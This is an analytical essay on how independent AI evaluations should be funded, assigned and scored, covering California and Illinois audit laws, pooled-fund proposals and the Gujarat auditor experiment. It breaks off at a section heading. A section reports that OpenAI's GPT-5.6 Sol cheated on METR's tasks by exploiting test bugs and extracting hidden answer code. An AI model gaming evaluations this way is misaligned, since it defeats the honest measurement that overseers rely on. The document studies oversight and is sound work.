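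CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that, under an earlier draft of the law, a developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate from a designated body. That would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the law as enacted, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

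A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering with the same agency. The text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to describe their methods and the standards they apply, and requires the agency to state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited but has no general duty to send a copy to the state.

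Illinois went further with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*). The Act takes effect in 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From then on, each company must retain an auditor every year to check whether it is following its own published safety framework.

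The company chooses that auditor. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, names no authority to designate them. The X Radio reports that amendments clarifying the auditors' qualifications addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

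| Law | Who approves evaluators | Who chooses one | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The company, if it wants an assessment | No recipient fixed |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a compulsory register | Not fixed, so normally the company | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | No designating authority | The company, every year from 2028 | The company and two state offices, with a redacted version for the public |

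Illinois officials have a formal right to the results, so these audits should qualify as joint commissions in the strict sense. But the company chooses the auditor alone, before the officials become involved, and the auditor knows that the company will decide whether to rehire it next year.

Connecticut is trying something closer to state selection, a voluntary pilot in which the state can pick up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Companies have fewer evaluators to choose from, but they still have an incentive to shop for a lenient one, because a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license IVOs and require very large developers to be assessed every six months.

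### A proposal to let companies pay but not choose

Kalkar and colleagues argue that licensing alone is not enough, because if companies can shop around, even competent evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. They compare these evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies needed the banks' fees, and a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

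Under the proposal, a law would require AI companies to pay into a pooled fund. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for which kinds of work, so a team qualified to assess AI tutors in schools would not automatically be qualified to assess hacking tools. A separately governed fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Neither AI companies nor IVOs would help govern the administrator.

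To win an assignment, an IVO would submit an evaluation plan, including its question, methods and evidence needs. An allocation committee would check the plan's technical quality and the IVO's expertise, staffing and security, and would compare prices only among the plans that pass. Committee members would serve fixed terms and would have to step aside if they had a conflict of interest. If several IVOs were suitable, the committee would choose by rotation or competition, taking account of official reviews of their earlier work. The company could object by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but it could not choose a replacement.

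The administrator would pay the IVO when it reached agreed milestones, such as completing data collection or submitting the final assessment. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Both the company and the designating body would receive the full report, which makes this a joint commission. The public would get a formal statement of the result and its limits.

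Having a committee appoint the evaluator addresses the evidence on affiliation better than the California or Illinois laws do, because the evaluator would not owe the appointment to the company under assessment. The company could also veto an appointment only on grounds it can prove. Britain offers a partial precedent. The Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm and make the firm pay, but it can also let the firm make the appointment, so the precedent supports appointment by the company as well.

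The main difficulty is that most of the necessary institutions do not exist, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. Companies could not buy a friendly evaluator, but they and politicians could lobby over who sits on the committee. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the designating body from political shifts, possibly by setting it up outside government. Even so, the fund administrator would operate under that body, so capturing it could affect both the pool and the assignments. Two of the paper's authors, including Chowdhury, also work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation organisation that might bid for such work, which is a reason to examine the details closely but doesn't make the argument wrong.

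The proposal also extends IVOs' work well beyond frontier developers to AI in everyday settings such as schools and hiring, and it raises the concern that current laws focus too heavily on catastrophic risks. A wider remit would bring in more sources of money and more kinds of expertise, but a small profession would have to cover many more assignments. Because the scheme needs a legislature that can compel payment, two rival governments could copy it only by agreeing on an administrator themselves.

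### Conflicts, rotation and cooling-off

Whichever method the sponsors use, they need to know about a candidate's ties before appointing them. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should step aside if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company under assessment. When there are several sponsors, the rule has to cover all of them and their competitors, because an evaluator who owns shares in Google, for example, has an interest in the findings about OpenAI.

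Disclosure works best when it asks for facts, such as past employers, contracts and shareholdings, rather than an assurance of impartiality. After the Murrie experiment, the researchers sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still thought that other people were the biased ones. Public-sector experts expected bias among private practitioners, older experts among younger ones, and newcomers among the experienced.

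AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from taking on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and from auditing its own work. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship. Once the rule takes effect, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would raise an obvious question about whether Accenture could carry out a covered audit of Anthropic. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the state's independence rules by following their own professional standards.

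Rotation limits how long one evaluator can serve the same company. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator 20 a year on a contract that the developer can renew annually, for up to five years in total. In the first year, the evaluator has 80 in future fees to lose by displeasing the developer. In the fourth year it has 20 to lose, and in the fifth nothing. A single, non-renewable five-year term that the developer could not end early would remove the threat of losing future fees from the start. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, have a protection of this kind, because separate trustees must consent before a member's contract ends.

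A new evaluator may also spot what its predecessor missed. The open internet connection in Irregular's test environment went unnoticed for months, and a newcomer would have had a reason to check the set-up. But each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, which takes time that evaluators often don't have. The METR team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had more material than it could read in six days on site. Having the old and new evaluators work together for a few months would preserve some of the old evaluator's knowledge, at extra cost.

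Cooling-off periods restrict movement between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. AB 1405 applies one to people who move from a company to an auditor: the auditor may not assign them to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An engineer who left Anthropic's safety team to join an evaluator in January could not audit that team's work in June, although the engineer's new colleagues could.

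The enacted law is much weaker on moves from auditor to company. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, but they may start negotiating as soon as it ends. Earlier drafts would have made them wait 12 months, according to the bill's history on CalMatters. Legislators dropped that rule, so a company could still reward an auditor with a later job, as Bernheim and Whinston described for regulators who retire into industry jobs.

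A longer ban might discourage people from evaluation work if it shut them out of the best-paid jobs in their field. The pool of candidates is already small, and Kalkar and colleagues say it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that shared social circles and ideas about risk could produce a "monoculture". Recruiting from those circles is quick, but the recruits may share blind spots even if none has a financial conflict.

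The rules can quickly shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose eight organisations can test whether a model would hide its aims from its developer. Two of them sell other services to the developer, one was founded by the developer's recent employees, and another has reached its term limit. If two of the remaining four are busy with other models, the sponsors have only two candidates, and neither a list with strikes nor a random draw offers much protection.

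Sponsors can reduce this drawback by barring individuals where possible, as AB 1405 does for former employees, and excluding whole organisations only for financial ties. If they have to waive a rule, they can publish the waiver and their reason. In the longer term they need more evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the pooled fund for training and grants to new entrants.

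## Paying the evaluator

A company under evaluation can influence the findings if it controls the evaluator's pay, even when a neutral body appoints the evaluator. Ordinary commercial terms can have an effect similar to that of a bribe.

### How ordinary payment bends findings

Softening one report can be worth much more to an evaluator than the fee for it, because a reputation for leniency can bring repeat business from the current client and attract others who want the same treatment. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

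Late payment gives a sponsor another way to pressure an evaluator. If most of the fee is due after the report arrives, a displeased sponsor can question the quality of the work and withhold the money, and a small evaluator with salaries to pay may not be able to wait. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required clients to pay for ratings upfront. An agency paid upfront can't lose that fee by disappointing the client, though it can still lose future fees.

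A contingent fee depends on the result. Few evaluators would sign a contract that pays double if they find a model safe, but milder incentives are easy to write into a contract, such as a bonus if the model launches on schedule. Shares in the developer create a similar incentive. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some assessors will come from AI companies and may hold shares they can't sell for some time.

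Other commercial work for the same sponsor can matter more to an evaluator than the evaluation fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. If an evaluator earns $1 million from testing a developer's models and $20 million from other work for the developer, rules about the testing fee protect less than 5% of the income it could lose.

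These pressures can bias an evaluation without anyone deciding to lie. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing how auditors are paid might do little good. Their experiment in India tested whether it helps.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system Duflo and colleagues studied, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants, and sends its report to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. It therefore answers to both, although only the plant chooses and pays it.

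The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. The audits were still unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

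The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 plants eligible for these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.

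The researchers also arranged back-checks, in which staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings it would cover. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

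The researchers also back-checked some plants that had stayed in the old system, and found that about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. But the back-checks found that 59% of plants were over the limit.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Many firms worked in both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution for plants in the reformed system than for their other clients. So the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms, and firms involved with clients could still report accurately. But some false reporting continued. In the reformed system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell in the band just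 below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. About one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the study.

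Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that false compliance reports fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 before the adjustment.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment, because every plant in the reformed system received the whole package. The parts also depended on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would still have allowed side payments from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with back-checks. Assigning auditors at random would have achieved little on its own if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

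One calculation suggests that the larger fee was not enough on its own to stop auditors from inventing readings. Auditors in the reformed system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but taking real readings cost them about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. On average, an auditor who cared only about money and did not expect to be checked would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

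Sponsors of AI evaluations could copy the assignment and the central payment more easily than the back-checks. A second team can re-run a hacking test and compare scores, but it has no equivalent way to measure whether a model would hide its aims from its developer. A bonus for "accuracy" on that question might only reward evaluators for guessing what the second team will think. Developers also have less reason to respond to an honest report if no regulator can penalise them for its contents.

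### METR and donated money

METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from OpenAI or any other AI company it investigates. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI.

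METR has also tightened its policy on individual donors. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

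The advantage of METR's funding is that no developer can threaten its payroll by cancelling a contract. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A firm hoping for another fee from Anthropic might have hesitated to publish that, but it might also have published it anyway, so this is only modest evidence that METR's funding made the difference.

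METR does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of AI models that the companies normally charge for by volume. It uses them in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR would have to pay for that use or do without.

Donors can influence an evaluator too. People who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding little danger, and the evaluator may know this. Nobody has shown that this pressure has affected METR's findings. The rule on METR's donation page doesn't mention investors in AI companies, whose ties to METR David Sacks has criticized.

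Large grants make the dependence easier to see. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies trends in the field. Its *Funders* page lists three grants in 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, totaling about $26 million, including $22.7 million in October. Epoch AI publishes the amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can judge how much one donor matters. METR's funding page names donors but doesn't give amounts.

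Donations may also be too small to fund the evaluators' work. METR's founder wrote that fundraising limited the organization's hiring, especially because AI companies pay so well. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a larger system of assessment.

### Anthropic's funding of Accenture

Direct funding solves the problem of scale. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, and the company can start spending without waiting for a legislature or a donor. Direct funding also puts the cost on the business that creates the need for evaluation.

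Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators until the pooled or government funding it prefers exists, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. One benefit of this mixture is that if Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and METR, which it doesn't, reach the same answer to the same question, Anthropic's money is less likely to explain that answer.

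The larger difficulty is Accenture and Anthropic's joint business group, which Anthropic (2025) described as a dedicated practice built around Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping businesses adopt the product it evaluates. A damaging finding about Claude could cost Accenture sales even if Anthropic did not complain, so paying the evaluation fee through a neutral fund would not remove the conflict.

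Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That gives Accenture a second reason to find frontier models safe enough for businesses to adopt. The two reasons offset each other only when Accenture is comparing the safety of the two companies' models.

In October 2026, Anthropic said that independent evaluators must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the evaluation team at Faculty, its AI business, may depend on them much more. Accenture could reduce the pressure on the team by keeping its pay and promotion separate from Claude sales, and by guaranteeing the team's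 budget if Anthropic ends the contract. Neither measure would satisfy the September open letter's condition on other business.

### What an evaluator loses when a sponsor leaves

Sharing the cost among several sponsors helps only if the evaluator can afford to lose any one of them. Imagine an evaluator with a budget of $10 million a year. Sponsor A pays 70%, B pays 20% and C pays 10%. The evaluator has $8 million of costs, mostly salaries, that it can't cut within a year.

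| Who leaves | Income left | Shortfall against fixed costs | Largest remaining sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 million | $5 million | B, with 67% |
| B | $8 million | None | A, with 88% |
| C | $9 million | None | A, with 78% |
| B and C | $7 million | $1 million | A, with 100% |

Losing A could force the evaluator to close, but it could survive losing B or C alone. B and C can endanger it only by leaving together. If A leaves, B's share of the evaluator's income rises from 20% to 67%, making B the new dominant sponsor. If B or C leaves, the evaluator depends even more on A.

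Paying in advance weakens these threats. Suppose the sponsors put four years of funding, $40 million, into an account held by a third party, with no refunds. If A withdraws in the first year, its $28 million stays in the account and the evaluator can work at full strength until the end of the fourth year. That gives it more than three years to find another sponsor.

The protection fades as the money runs out. By the fourth year, the evaluator again knows that A's departure would leave it $5 million short the following January. A rolling arrangement avoids this by having the sponsors top up the account each January to three years' budget, or $30 million. If A stops paying just after a top-up, the evaluator is covered for three full years. If it cuts spending to $8 million at once and B and C keep paying their $3 million a year, it can last five years.

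The account holder should release the money on fixed dates or for completed work, whatever the findings. A clause that lets A reclaim its money if it is "dissatisfied" would again let A threaten to withhold payment. Advance payment also reduces the evaluator's incentive to work hard, so the sponsors still need to check the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Advance payment protects only the fee, so A could still cancel other contracts with the evaluator or restrict its access to records.

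### Direct fees, equal shares, levies and pooled funds

With direct fees, each sponsor negotiates its own contribution. This is the quickest arrangement to set up, and it suits sponsors of very different sizes. But it easily produces a split like 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the sponsor that pays most will often expect the most attention.

Equal shares remove the dominant payer. In the example, A, B and C would each pay about $3.3 million. But if any of them left, the evaluator would have $6.7 million, $1.3 million less than its fixed costs. With unequal shares, only A's departure would leave it short. Equal shares therefore work better if the remaining sponsors must cover a missing share until the end of the year, much as either side in an English court case can be liable for a joint expert's whole fee. Equal shares can also price out small sponsors, since C's bill more than triples. A government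 and an industry may accept equal shares more easily than rival companies of different sizes do. Both government and industry have long funded the Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution.

A levy sets contributions by a formula. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated this payment at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The amount grows with the industry, and nobody has to negotiate it each year. The shares can still be unequal. If A, B and C spent $14 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion, they would pay the same $7 million, $2 million and $1 million as in the example.

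Whether A can leave therefore matters more than the formula. If the levy is voluntary, A has the same power as before. If the law requires it, A has to lobby for a lower rate, which is slower and more visible than cancelling a contract. The evaluator's income would still drop to $6.5 million if A halved its spending, even if nobody meant to punish the evaluator.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that their levy go into a pooled fund that selects and pays the evaluators, as in Kalkar and colleagues' proposal. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, would bring the founding contributors together and provide the initial funding.

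A fund like this removes the direct commercial tie, so a developer can't punish one evaluator by cancelling its fee. The developer can still threaten to stop contributing to the fund. If A voluntarily provides 70% of the money, the administrator has a reason to avoid evaluators that A dislikes, and readers may never learn why those evaluators stopped receiving work. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal is stronger on this point because the law would require companies to contribute. Without such a law, the best substitute is for companies to pay their contributions several years in advance.

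To replace direct payment, the fund would probably also have to be larger than Koivula and Tlaie proposed, which would require a higher contribution rate. Anthropic's planned $200 million a year is four times the highest contribution they estimated for any one company. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of Anthropic's money will build up the field rather than pay for particular evaluations.

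Government funding avoids dependence on developers, but a government may prefer a particular result, especially about a company it regards as a national champion. Two rival governments cannot tax each other, so they could fund an evaluator by paying in advance into an account in a third country.

Whoever holds the money should keep some of it for repeat tests by a second team. Re-testing one result in five, as in Gujarat, would add about 20% to the cost of testing if each repeat cost as much as the original.

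## Agreeing the question, the test and the scoring rule

Once the sponsors have chosen an evaluator and arranged its funding, they have to agree on what it should find out. "Is this model safe?" is too vague, because a developer may mean safe with its usual safeguards in place, while a regulator may mean safe even after a criminal has found a way round them. If the sponsors leave this open, the evaluator has to pick a meaning, and that choice may decide the result. A sponsor that dislikes the result can then accuse the evaluator of bias, although the disagreement is between the sponsors. Microsoft and OpenAI took this risk when they signed an agreement that referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, without setting a criterion for deciding when it had been achieved.

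Sponsors can agree on terms more easily before the evaluator has any results, because none of them knows which rule will help it. This helps less if the developer has already run the same test in private, because the developer can then bargain for the rule under which its model does well. The other sponsors can ask to see the developer's results before they negotiate, or have the evaluator write new tasks.

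The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to a network of government institutes that test AI. The members agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. France's institute recommends working out which decision the evaluation will inform and which results would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a regulator would do the same thing whether a model succeeded 10% or 30% of the time, the sponsors needn't argue about a scoring rule that only moves the result between those figures.

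### Terms to fix before anyone sees a result

Suppose a developer and a regulator want to know whether a new model could break into company networks. They might fix seven terms as follows. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a token limit caps how much work it can do.)

| Term | What the sponsors might agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can take over a small company's network without human help |
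| System version | The version the developer plans to release, with its safeguards switched off |
| Test set | 50 simulated networks that the developer has not seen |
| Tools and computing budget | A command line, no internet access, and 10 attempts per network with up to 5 million tokens each |
| Scoring rule | The model takes a network if it gains administrator access in at least one attempt; access through a flaw in the test software counts as a failure |
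| Threshold | The developer must add safeguards if the model takes 10 or more networks |
| Invalid runs | The evaluator repeats any attempt in which the test software breaks, and reports how often this happened |

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts. A regulator might prefer the 65% figure because a real attacker can keep trying, while the developer might prefer the 10% figure. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report that one model solved 45 of 79 hacking tasks in some attempts but not in others.

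A threshold can also be ambiguous. If the model takes 8 of the 50 networks, its success rate is 16%, below the 20% implied by the table. But with so few networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 29%, so the regulator could argue that the true rate may be above the threshold. The sponsors in the table avoid this argument by setting the threshold as a count. They could be more cautious by requiring safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds 20%.

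Invalid runs can change a result just as easily. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and bugs in the test software interfere with 15 of the 50 it fails. Its score is 50% if those 15 tasks count as failures and 59% if the evaluator leaves them out. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, models ran into bugs in the test software on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The models could still have solved those tasks in other ways, so neither rule is obviously right.

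### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time, not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

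The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
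|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can do by any means, but a trick that exploits a bug in METR's tests may not work on ordinary software. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

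METR did not carry out this evaluation for opposed sponsors, but if it had, each could have accurately quoted a different figure from the same report. A developer that wanted lighter safeguards could have cited 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. A regulator that wanted stronger safeguards could have cited more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The same developer might have preferred the higher figure when selling the model to customers.

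An agreed rule would prevent the sponsors from choosing between the numbers afterwards, but it wouldn't make the chosen number reliable. METR already had a standard rule and still did not consider any of the three figures robust. The terms of reference should therefore let the evaluator report that it has no reliable measurement. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This is weaker evidence than a successful test would provide, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

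METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The sponsors should therefore agree on the instructions too, including which shortcuts to forbid.

### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that studies progress towards AGI. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model takes to solve the games compared with people. To run the test, ARC Prize needs a harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember from one move to the next.

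ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness offers every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%, for about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%.

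The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it tests all their models under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is better for showing what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the model's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but a rival could truthfully cite its 62.7% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people, including TNW's own journalists, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol on that harness, but the mixed comparison makes it look almost 13 times as high.

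The argument about harnesses began before Astra's release. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of long histories. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

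OpenAI's technical argument was reasonable, and other researchers can check it on the public games. But the company looked for a fault because the score was low, and it would have had less reason to investigate a surprisingly high one. If sponsors look for errors only in results they dislike, the corrections will push scores in their favor, even if every correction is valid. An evaluator can reduce this bias by checking surprisingly good results as carefully as surprisingly bad ones.

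ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labelled scores from both harnesses. This works well for readers who want to understand a model, but a sponsor that has to act on a threshold needs a single deciding score. If stronger safeguards became compulsory at 80%, Astra would need them under one harness but not the other, so the sponsors would have to choose the harness in advance.

### What happened when governments tested models together

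Teams can get different answers even when they have no obvious reason to disagree. The best evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

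Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the network's three published joint tests and found no later ones.

| Test | Who took part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; the other members contributed, though the US role was small | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language part | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, plus cybersecurity tests |
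| AI agents, July 2025 | Every member except the US; Singapore led on fraud and data leaks, the UK on cybersecurity | Two unnamed models as agents in each part | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking tasks |

The institutes planned and ran these tests themselves, mainly to improve their methods. They were not judging a model for sponsors with opposed interests, so the tests show how much results can vary even when everyone is cooperating.

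In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same model a set of school mathematics problems. At first their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the model's answers differently, and they had set different limits on the length of its output. After the teams fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

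The teams' reading comprehension scores also differed, with the US at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones. If the threshold had been 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test. Debugging couldn't remove this difference, because it came from how hard each team chose to work at getting the model's best performance. The network has since agreed that this choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A regulator worried about skilled attackers would want to see the model's best performance, whereas a company buying the model might care more about how it performs in ordinary use.

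The later tests showed how hard it is to agree on scoring. In the language test, Singapore ran the main tests and had an AI model score the answers, and human annotators then checked its scores. Its scores differed from the annotators' more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

Agents were harder to score. In the fraud and data-leak tasks, two AI judges disagreed with human annotators 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the judge and the language. Some disagreements were about what the rule meant. When an agent began a harmful task but then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished. It was also unclear whether an agent should pass if it sent a doctor personal data that hadn't been anonymised. The organisers had to rewrite the judges' instructions because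 the originals listed only ways to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend early agreement on how to score ambiguous tasks.

The institutes divided the hacking tests in a way that opposed sponsors could copy. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia shared a baseline of 10 attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each team then varied particular settings while holding the others constant. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate but not the other's, and doubling the token limit made almost no difference. In a joint commission, the official result could come from the baseline settings, and each sponsor could choose a few variations to test whether the result changes.

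The division of work also affects who has power over the finding. In all three tests, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the agent test, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models, and its tasks were scored under Singapore's framework. They caution that the published records may be incomplete and don't show whether Kenya chose this role. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A sponsor that supplies tasks but doesn't help set the scoring rule has limited influence over what the results mean.

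### Preregistration, changes and equal notice

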